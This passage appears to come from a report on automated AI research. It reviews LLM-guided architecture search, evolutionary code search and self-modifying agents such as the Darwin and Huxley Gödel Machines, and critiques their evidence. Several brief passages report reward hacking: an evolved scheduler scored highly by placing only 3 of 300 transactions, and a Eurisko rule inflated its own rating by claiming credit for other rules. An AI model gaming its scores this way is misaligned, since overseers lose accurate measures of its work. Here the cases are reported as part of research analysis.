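| With scores reused for programs that behave identically | 13% |
| With half of the populations evolving on handwritten digits | 27% |
| With weak programs stopped early | 53% |
| All populations on handwritten digits, without early stopping | 0% |

Stopping weak programs early saved about three-quarters of the computation, and the success rate went up, so at least this waste was unnecessary. Reusing scores also helped, but that shortcut deliberately keeps all the different programs that behave the same way, because a later mutation might improve one and not another. The method also deletes the oldest program instead of the worst.

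Evolving half of the populations on a different task, which also seems wasteful because the final test used only CIFAR-10 images, appeared to help. The success rate was 27% rather than 13%, but that is a difference of only about four runs out of 30 and may be chance. Using only digits failed completely. These searches lasted five days and looked for programs of a few dozen instructions. A shortcut that is harmless there could still remove a stepping stone in a search that has to go from a worm's nervous system to a human brain. Biological evolution, the only search known to have covered that distance, took none of the shortcuts.

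## Language models as guides to architecture search

The searches in the previous section combined parts people had chosen in advance. A language model can instead write each new design as code, drawing on the papers and software in its training data. The search space then includes nearly any network the model can write.

The search runs as a loop. A program selects some earlier designs and their scores from a record and puts them in the model's prompt. The model writes code for a new design, and the computer trains and scores the network, then adds the code and score to the record for later prompts. In the speedup formula, a good model raises both *p*, the chance that a proposal is good enough, and *c*, the work of choosing it.

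Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) made this method widely known. It works on problems where a computer can score the answer, from pure mathematics to the code that runs on graphics chips. The company has not released the system, so independent experiments mostly use open ones such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes another open system with many of the usual parts. The system keeps separate populations of programs, called islands, and occasionally copies the best programs from one island to another. To refine a good program, it picks a parent with a probability inversely proportional to its rank, so the best program is ten times as likely to be picked as the tenth best. The prompt contains the parent, a few of its ancestors and some other programs as "inspirations", and the model rewrites a passage of the parent. The inspirations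 replace recombination, because splicing two programs together mechanically would usually break them.

### How ASI-ARCH designs a network

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, applied the loop to architectures, using a system called ASI-ARCH to search for better forms of *linear attention*. In a transformer, the usual architecture of large language models, the attention layers compare each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. A linear-attention network instead updates a fixed-size memory after each token, so the computation only doubles, but the network can use only what fits in that memory. The search started from DeltaNet, a human design that uses the error in its latest prediction to correct its memory.

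ASI-ARCH keeps a pool of the 50 highest-scoring designs. For each proposal, it draws one parent from the top ten and four more examples from the other 40. It also retrieves notes from a library of about 150 entries, which the researchers compiled from about 100 papers on linear attention. A language model then writes the idea and the code together. Further model calls check that the idea is new and that the code has no obvious faults, such as letting the network see the tokens it must predict. If training crashes, a debugging agent uses the error log to repair the code. A monitor stops any run that trains at less than half DeltaNet's speed.

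The score gives equal weight to the improvement over DeltaNet in training error, the improvement on benchmark questions, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance. An S-shaped curve compresses the first two, so a huge improvement counts for little more than a moderate one. After each experiment, a language model compares the design with its parent and near relatives and writes an analysis for later prompts.

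Testing every design at full size would have taken far too much computation, so the researchers used three stages:

| Stage | Weights per network | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 experiments, 1,350 designs passed |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 150 designs tested, 105 selected |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 designs tested |

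The exploration used about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 per experiment, and the whole project used about 20,000. At six operations per weight per token, an exploratory run took about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and a final run took nearly 1,000 times as much.

The best of the five final designs averaged 52.01% on 14 benchmarks, 0.97 percentage points more than DeltaNet. Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The winning network has several paths for short-range and long-range information, each with its own gate, so they can all be open at once. In similar designs, giving one path more influence leaves less for the others.

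### Where the ideas came from

Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each component in the designs. The classification is only as reliable as that model's judgment, but the differences are large.

| Origin of the idea | All designs | The 105 selected designs |
|---|---|---|
| Library of human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Analyses of earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| The model's own invention | 10.1% | 6.6% |

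The selected designs relied more on earlier experiments and less on invention than the others did. They also used a narrower set of parts, mostly gates and convolutions, and rarely included exotic ideas such as mechanisms borrowed from physics.

People may not need to compile the library. In a later test, GPT-5.5 chose and summarised the papers, and the search reached a best score of 2.55 out of 3 after 120 results, compared with 2.52 using the human-made library. That difference is smaller than the one between two runs with the human-made library, which scored 2.52 and 2.43. Both libraries still drew on human research.

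The researchers also compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-ARCH produced a usable design in 37.4% of its attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve. ASI-ARCH's best training error was 6.4% lower than DeltaNet's, and its best benchmark score was 9.2% higher. OpenEvolve's best training error was 0.9% lower than DeltaNet's, and its best benchmark score was 6.2% higher.

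This is good evidence that a system built for architecture research wastes fewer attempts. It is weaker evidence that the designs were better, because the best of 45 will usually beat the best of 10 even when both groups are equally good. The budget was also measured in attempts, which leaves out the extra model calls that ASI-ARCH may use for checking and debugging. The reduction in GPU time is probably smaller than the 4.5-fold difference in usable designs, since code that fails before training uses very little GPU time.

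Press reports have attributed the figures from this search to another system. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general successor from an overlapping team and reports the same 1,773 rounds, 105 designs and best gain of 0.97 points. The architecture results in the two papers therefore almost certainly come from one search and count as one piece of evidence. The newer work in *ASI-Evolve* concerns training data and learning algorithms. The system found a method for cleaning training text that raised average benchmark scores by 3.96 points. Its best reinforcement-learning algorithms beat an established one, GRPO, by up to 11.67 points on a 30-question mathematics competition from 2024, or three to four more correct answers.

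New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* credited ASI-Evolve with the gain of 0.97 points, compared this with 0.34 points "achieved by a human" and concluded that the system was "nearly three times faster at improving itself". The ratio compares the accuracy of two kinds of network and does not measure speed. ASI-ARCH is a guided search rather than a self-improving one, because the new networks took no part in the searching. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 proposed and checked the designs in the main search, and neither model changed as a result.

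### How much the new designs improved

Eight of the 14 benchmarks had already influenced the search, and six were new. The gains over DeltaNet were much smaller on the new ones:

| Design | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ASI-ARCH design | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| Average of the five designs | +0.77 | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
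| Gated DeltaNet | −0.67 | −0.46 | −0.58 |

Xu and colleagues argue that the gains on new benchmarks rule out the possibility that the search had merely overfitted to its own tests. The gains were smaller than on those tests, which suggests some overfitting, but all five designs still scored at least slightly higher than Mamba2 on the new benchmarks.

Such comparisons are unstable. Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 0.94 points higher than DeltaNet on seven benchmarks in networks of 340 million weights, but 0.58 points lower across the 14 at 1.3 billion weights. A reversal of that size makes a lead of 0.97 points less impressive, especially as the results include only one score per design and no error ranges.

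The small-scale first test also ranked the designs badly. The selected design with the highest benchmark score at 20 million weights ranked in the lower half of the 105 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at the smaller size, where the leader had beaten it by 4.09. A test that ranks passing designs badly can still be good at rejecting poor ones, and all 105 had already passed. But the search chose its parents using the small-scale scores, so it may have neglected some designs that would have done best in larger networks.

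The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every network trained on 15 billion tokens, but DeltaNet could have trained on about 18 billion in the time the fastest of the five new designs needed, and about 22 billion in the time the slowest needed. A comparison with equal training time would therefore have been less favourable to the new designs.

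Nobody knows whether the gains would hold in a large model. A final run took about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one four-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4. There is some evidence that the ideas work in other networks of modest size. The system summarised the selected designs as general rules and used them to modify three other architectures with 340 million weights, which gained 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points. The largest gain was in GLA, the most similar of the three to DeltaNet.

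### Whether the search sped up

The number of selected designs grew almost in a straight line with the number of experiments, so the success rate stayed roughly constant, at about one in 17 (105 designs from 1,773 experiments). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that more computation reliably leads to more discoveries. But if the accumulated record had been improving the proposals, successes should have become more frequent, since all 105 designs had only to beat the same human baselines. The total also depends on how many designs the researchers chose to test. They tested only about 150 of the 1,350 that passed the first stage, and roughly 70% of the 150 succeeded.

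A count of successes does not measure how good the best design is, either. In one of the later runs, the best score reached 2.35 within the first 20 results and stayed there through the hundredth, then rose to 2.52 by the 120th. In the main search, training error and benchmark scores kept improving after 900 experiments, although the compressed score began to level off. About 78% of the selected designs found after that point had parents from the first 900, so the later part of the search mostly produced new variations on older designs instead of building on recent ones.

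### Sampling without evolution

The comparison with OpenEvolve leaves open how much the evolutionary part of such systems contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests this by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two very simple methods that leave out evolution, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve project. In *independent sampling*, the model receives the same prompt repeatedly and a program keeps the best answer. In *sequential sampling*, later prompts also include a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

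Independent sampling did better than ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and did worse on five. Sequential sampling did better on four, tied on two and did worse on three. Sequential sampling was therefore about as good as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling was somewhat worse, though still surprisingly close for a method that never learns from its results.

Changing the problem helped far more than changing the search method. On one problem, an inequality where a smaller bound is better, all three methods improved the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem in a form that was easier to optimise and covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. The searches could not have made this change to the search space themselves, because the program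 that scored the answers was fixed.

Expert hints in the prompt also affected results. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve reached the previous best result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains such hints, but in only one of three runs without them. When a comparison gives two systems different prompts, a difference in their results may therefore come from the hints.

The comparison has several weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because the experiments were expensive, and results vary between runs. It also used a mixture of three Gemini 2.5 models, two of them cheaper and weaker, while the simple methods used only the strongest. The budget may have been too small for evolution to show its full advantage. The kissing number is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, both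 simple methods found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, but AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with far more computation and expert knowledge.

Gideoni and colleagues also tested the searches on designing scaffolds, the ordinary code around a language model, for answering competition mathematics questions. The searches scored each scaffold on only three passes through the questions, so they tended to select ones that had scored well by chance. On new questions, every automatically designed scaffold did worse than a simple majority vote among several answers. When the researchers repeated the tests ten times, they found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling.

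### What evolution is worth in tokens

A proposal in an evolutionary search takes more computation than an independent sample because its prompt includes earlier programs. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in 600 runs of three evolutionary systems, including OpenEvolve, on five tasks. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent sample. Comparisons that give each method the same number of proposals therefore let the evolutionary method use about six times as many tokens.

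With equal numbers of tokens, evolution led by 5% or less, or not at all, on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and system. It led by 23% to 28% on the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage largely disappears except on tasks like this one, where further edits to a good program keep improving it.

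The same data look quite different when converted into a speedup. The researchers also report how much independent sampling gained from the last doubling of its budget. If every further doubling added the same percentage, the extra sampling needed to catch up with evolution would be:

| Task | Evolution's lead at equal tokens | Sampling's gain from its last doubling | Extra budget for sampling to catch up |
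|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23% to 28% | 1.37% | about 40,000 to 300,000 times |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% | 0.44% | about 20 to 500 times |
| Planning data transfers | −1% to 5% | 3.63% | at most about 3 times |
| Scheduling requests to a language model | 0% | 0.38% | none |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 0.00% | sampling would never catch up |

These are rough extrapolations from rounded figures, and the gains from doubling usually shrink, so the true factors may be larger. They show that a small lead in score can mean a very large speedup once further sampling has stopped improving the score. A few percent can also matter in architecture search, where ASI-ARCH's best design scored only 1.9% higher than DeltaNet in relative terms.

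The comparison may also understate evolution's lead, because it had to stop when the independent samples ran out, about a fifth of the way through the logged evolutionary search, while evolution was still improving. But evolution had sometimes won by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. One program for scheduling transactions scored five times the baseline by placing only three of the 300 transactions. When the researchers reran the programs and required all 300, evolution's lead on that task fell to between 2% and 4%.

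The results depend on how long a search runs and how often it restarts. In a companion paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues report that on one task, the system that looked worst of three in a single run was the best when each ran 40 times and kept its best result. Many developers still do not make even the simplest comparison, with a random search given an equal budget. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared in this way.

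Some matched comparisons do favour more elaborate searches. In *TurboEvolve*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested four evolutionary systems on eight tasks with two language models, running each combination five times. At equal cost, their system had the best result in 15 of 16 cases. It requests several different programs in one reply, so they share the cost of a single prompt, and it requests more of them when progress stalls. On average, it spent 71% less than OpenEvolve to produce the same number of programs. On one problem, they replaced the joint replies with separate ones and got worse results from almost the same number of programs, so the gain there did not come from cheaper prompts alone. The main comparison included only evolutionary systems, so it does not show how much any of them improves on plain sampling.

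*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares evolution with repeated prompting for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. Each method made 64 proposals in each of ten runs. Evolution kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few proposals. Giving both methods the same number of proposals favours evolution, but repeated prompting levelled off so early that several times as many proposals might not have helped it much.

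### Why sampling from a language model is not undirected

A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and code, and this knowledge shapes every sample it produces. Independent sampling is therefore not a random baseline, even though it uses no feedback from earlier results.

AutoML-Zero's experiments show roughly how much this knowledge helps. Even with a short list of suitable instructions, only about one random program in 10⁷ could learn linear regression acceptably. A modern language model will write such a program on nearly every attempt, so it raises *p* by a factor of around ten million on this task before it has seen any scores. An evolutionary loop added to such a model can only reduce the failures that remain.

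The success of simple sampling therefore suggests, if anything, that most of the guidance in these systems comes from what people already know, so it is not an argument for blind search. Xu Weixian, who led the work on ASI-Evolve, made a similar point in an interview quoted by New Atlas. He rejected the label "blind evolution" and said that people always propose the initial purpose and the core ideas.

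The budgets of these experiments don't include the work of acquiring that knowledge. The 20,000 GPU-hours for ASI-ARCH exclude training the language models and the years of research behind the 100 papers in its library. Excluding them is reasonable for someone deciding whether to run such a search now, because the models and papers already exist. But it makes the figure a poor guide to how much work it would take to find designs in areas where people have not yet published useful ideas.

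### Research agents in 2026

A language model can also choose the range of designs that a conventional search explores. In *AgentNAS*, described in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the model writes a starting design for the task and builds a search space around it, and an automated search refines the design within that space. On all but one of the completed tasks, starting from the model's own design gave better results than starting from a standard published network. Even when it started from a published network, the system beat an older method on two tasks, using 160 evaluations instead of 500. This fits the finding of Gideoni and colleagues that the choice of search space can matter more than the search method.

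*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent's ten-week attempt to improve an unusual image-recognition network. The network's attention layers compared its internal features with one another instead of parts of the image. The agent tested about 100 ideas one at a time, using about 2,400 GPU-hours.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, but the first idea produced 21.41 points of that gain, or about 80%. It gave each attention block a small feedforward network, a standard part of transformers that the starting design lacked, so the agent had mostly repaired a weak starting point. Of the 29 ideas from the 14th to the 42nd, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points.

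The researchers then let the agent search the literature and told it that it could change the code as well as the settings. The share of ideas that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%, and progress resumed, though in small steps. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the workflow mattered at least as much as the model's ability. That is plausible, but with one agent, one run and several changes made together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

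The workflow kept a change only if it raised the score, which made the agent a hill-climber. In the last stage, on the larger ImageNet collection, only two of 18 ideas helped, and accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%. The agent repeatedly recommended a fundamentally different kind of design in its notes, but it usually went on to propose another small variation on the current best one. It also carried over training settings from CIFAR-10 that hurt performance on a harder dataset, and it did not recheck them until a person told it to.

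In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent a search from getting stuck in this way. Sixteen agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received profiles of different scientific fields, such as adaptive filtering and dynamical systems. They kept private notes and shared their results. A scheduling rule gave more turns to agents whose ideas had recently improved on the team's best design, while still returning to those with few attempts. The team had 80 turns and trained 63 networks, each with 150 million weights. Training each one took about 100 times as much computation as one of ASI-ARCH's exploratory runs, so this search tested far fewer candidates much more thoroughly.

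Its best design adds a second, simpler memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human design. One agent introduced the new memory, another changed how the network addressed it, and a third adjusted the size of the corrections. The third agent's next revision updated the old memory before the new one, which improved word prediction but made reasoning and retrieval worse. A fourth agent reversed the order, which produced the best design. Under the rule in Safdar and Saadeldin's experiment, the agent would have discarded the worse version and gone back to the previous one, although its log would still have recorded the failure.

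In networks of 1.3 billion weights, the new design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category with equal training computation. Its average accuracy on common-sense questions was 54.53%, compared with 52.65% for Gated DeltaNet-2. Its advantage in retrieving facts from long texts shrank from 21 points on the rough measure used during the search to four points in a full test of the same small networks, and to 0.4 points in the larger ones. The first two measures are not on the same scale, but the search had clearly overestimated this benefit.

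The elaborate organisation seems to have helped. The full team's best design scored 1.04 on a combined measure of improvement, compared with 0.54 without the scientific profiles, 0.56 without private notes and 0.76 when the agents took equal turns. Each version apparently ran only once, and chance could account for some of the differences, since the measure's unit is based on how much the underlying scores varied in preliminary experiments. Every version also kept the shared record of proposals and results, so Liu and colleagues compare organised teams with one another, but not with the same model making 80 independent proposals.

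## Systems that modify their own code

In the previous section's searches, the language models that proposed new designs stayed the same. Several other programs have edited their own rules or code, and most of them scored higher over time.

A system's score can rise without the system getting better at making improvements, because a guided search with a fixed method also finds better designs over time. Few experiments have tested for such a gain directly, by giving an early and a late version of the improver the same starting design and budget and comparing the results.

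### Eurisko and its author

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko around 1980 as the successor to his Automated Mathematician (AM). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose, extend and evaluate mathematical concepts. AM could change the concepts but not the heuristics. Eurisko stored its heuristics as objects in the programming language Lisp, so one heuristic could alter another and the program could test the result.

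Eurisko's best-known success came in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. Lenat entered fleets designed with Eurisko in the American national tournament in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. The first fleet consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, which the other players had not expected. Between runs, Lenat looked through the results, discarded the unpromising ones and steered the program towards the rest. He estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%.

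Eurisko had no reliable way to identify good rules. One rule searched for highly rated rules and added its own name to the list of their creators, which gave it a very high rating although it had done no useful work. Ren and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that the program depended on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive heuristics by hand. The fleets got better, but Lenat did so much of the judging that nobody can say how much better Eurisko became at improving its own rules.

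Lenat later argued that AM had succeeded partly because a small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical function. Heuristics are more complicated, and random changes to them seldom made sense until he designed a special language for describing them. In 1984 he turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, because he had come to see the lack of it as the main obstacle.

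### Rewriting only after a proof

Eurisko kept rules that seemed to work. Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a much stricter standard in *Goedel Machines*. A Gödel machine changes its code only when it has proved that the change is worth making.

The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part acts in the world and collects reward, while the other searches for proofs. The proofs rest on axioms that describe the computer, the machine's own program, its surroundings and its *utility*, such as its total expected future reward. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more expected utility than continuing to search. As soon as the searcher finds one, the machine switches. The new program can differ from the old one in any part, including the proof searcher.

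This test is demanding because it compares the rewrite with continued searching. Suppose the current program would collect 100 units of reward if it never changed, and a rewrite would collect 105. The machine might still do better to wait if it could expect to find a rewrite that would collect 120. The proof has to account for this possibility and for the reward lost while searching. Schmidhuber can therefore call the machine's rewrites globally optimal, not just improvements, provided the axioms are true.

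Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore never be able to make some beneficial rewrites, because it cannot prove that they help. The practical obstacles are much worse. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a tool for running tests. The tool should help, but one that suits a particular setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to predict how a language model with billions of weights will respond to the tool, and no known axioms make that prediction possible.

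The search for proofs would also take far too long. Schmidhuber proves that the initial searcher has the best possible order of complexity, but this result ignores constant factors. In Levin's universal search, these factors are too large to find even short programs in practice. A Gödel machine that finds no proof keeps running its original code.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Later systems replaced the proof with a test. The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to work on. A new improver's score is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks, which directly measures how well it improves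 code.

With GPT-4, successive rounds of self-improvement raised the average score on new examples of a test problem, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they lowered it. A likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 often wrote changes that did well on the examples used for selection but made the improver worse in general. Both models' weights stayed fixed, so the experiment tested only whether a model could write a better program for using itself.

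Zhang and colleagues object that such a score does not always reflect the abilities a system needs to improve itself. Their solution was to use programming for both the task and the self-improvement.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold. The agent has one tool that runs commands and another that displays and overwrites files. The program that runs the search keeps an *archive* of agents and repeats five steps.

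The program first chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. It calculates each agent's weight by putting its score through an S-shaped curve centred on 50% and dividing the result by one plus the number of its working children. With no working children, an agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, so it is about as likely to be chosen as the weaker agent with none.

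A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent writes this change into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and if it does well enough, it attempts 50 more. On the more expensive of the two benchmarks, the best agents attempt another 140. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

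The expensive benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which uses hidden tests to check whether an agent has fixed real problems in open-source Python projects. The other was Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%.

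Programmers would recognize most of the discovered changes. The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one.

The language models themselves never changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the self-editing, and either Claude or OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks, depending on the benchmark. The rules for choosing parents, testing children and keeping the archive also stayed fixed, as did the procedure by which o1 suggested improvements. Zhang and colleagues imagine future versions that rewrite their own training code, but did not try this because training a language model takes so much computation.

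### How much self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues tested how much each part mattered by removing it and running the search again for 80 iterations. With a *fixed modifier*, the original agent made every edit, including edits to the improved agents. Without an archive, the system always built on its latest working version. A third variant kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

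| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The fixed modifier produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so about 60% of the progress did not require the modifier to improve. The remaining 11 and 10 points are evidence that the evolved agents were also better at editing agents.

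The share of new agents that still worked supports the same conclusion. In the full SWE-bench search, 51.3% of new agents (about 41) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (about 26) under the fixed modifier. But this measures only how often an edit leaves the agent usable, not how much the edit improves it.

The archive mattered even more than self-modification. Without it, a bad edit became the starting point for all later versions. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A hill-climbing search accepts only improvements, so it would have discarded both, which is how such searches fail in deceptive landscapes.

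These comparisons have weaknesses. The SWE-bench scores come from a single run. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the paper doesn't report one for the ablations. A difference of ten points on 50 tasks amounts to only five tasks.

A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. Better agents tend to use more computation on each task, which probably explains part of the difference in cost. The version without self-modification might have closed some of the performance gap with another $12,000, although its progress had already slowed sharply.

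### What the scores mean on other tasks and models

SWE-bench Verified is a flawed benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that advanced models had seen some of its problems during training. OpenAI also audited 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions.

These faults make the 50.0% score unreliable as a measure of general programming ability. They affect the comparison between the first and last agents less, because both used the same model on the same tasks, though a new scaffold might still have scored higher by eliciting solutions the model had memorized. The 200 tasks also came from only three software projects, with about three-quarters from the web framework Django.

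The o1 model even saw the hidden tests when it suggested improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign that the agents had copied answers into their code. Better evidence comes from moving the finished agents to models and tasks that the search had not used:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
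| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench transferred well, doing almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there. The Polyglot agent transferred much less. With each of the two Claude models, it solved about three more of the 225 exercises than the starting agent, which could easily be chance. Only the SWE-bench agent's results strongly support general improvement, though Zhang and colleagues read all these results as evidence of it.

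The large gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also shows how weak the first scaffold was. OpenHands, a scaffold built by people, had already solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached roughly the same level without human help, but it did not exceed what people had achieved with that model.

All six transfer tests show that a finished agent can solve other tasks, but not that it has become better at improving agents for those tasks.

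### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents largely by their own scores, on the assumption that a better programmer will write better changes to itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this assumption is often wrong. An agent with a low score may have descendants that score much higher than those of an agent with a high score.

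Their system therefore rates an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The rating is the share of attempted tests that the whole clade has passed. Suppose one agent passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 15 of 60, while another passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 33 of 60. The first agent has the higher score, but its clade has passed 30% of its tests, compared with 53% for the second, so the second agent is more likely to become a parent.

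The choice is partly random. For each agent, the program draws a plausible success rate from a probability distribution based on its clade's results, then picks the agent with the highest draw. Agents with few results have wide distributions, so the program still sometimes picks them. As the budget runs out, the distributions narrow and the search concentrates on the clades that have done best.

The program also separates creating agents from testing them, and it tests an agent on one task at a time. A child that fails its first few tasks therefore no longer uses up a fixed block of tests. The program creates a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

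Wang and colleagues checked how well different ratings predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. They left the most closely related results out of the clade rating, because including them would have given away part of the answer. On SWE-bench, the correlation was 0.78 for the clade rating and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's rating. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.38. These figures give more weight to ratings based on more tests. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench correlations were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41.

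The clade rating still does not separate an agent's skill at editing code from the quality of its own code as a starting point. Either can give the agent excellent descendants, which raise its rating.

Wang and colleagues link the rating to the Gödel machine by proving that somebody who knew the true expected success of every clade could reproduce the machine's decisions about which changes to accept. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses none of the budget, that every edit uses the same share of it, and that only the final agent counts. The real system only estimates each clade's expected success from a limited number of tests, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

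In the main experiment, three systems started from the same agent and had up to 800 tests each. The third was the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), an earlier system that edits its own code but lacks the Darwin Gödel Machine's open-ended exploration.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | stopped by repeated errors | 25.4% | 572 hours |
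| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 hours | 27.1% | 2,385 hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 hours | 30.5% | 347 hours |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench is two tasks. Its savings in time are much larger, but some of them come from better scheduling rather than a better choice of parents. The hours include time that reserved processors spent waiting for other work to finish, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces that waiting by running edits and tests at the same time. The savings therefore don't show that it needed fewer tests.

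A longer search using the small model GPT-5 mini, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench problems, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on 207 problems from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, with the same model. This is a real gain over the starting agent but a tie with SWE-agent, since 0.5 points is a single problem.

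With the stronger GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 48.8% of those problems. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 48.3%, but the models differ, so these results don't show which scaffold is better. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently reran this method to compare it with their own and got mixed results. This method's Polyglot-evolved scaffold fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on a harder benchmark, while its SWE-bench scaffold gained 10 and 25 points with two other models.

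### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

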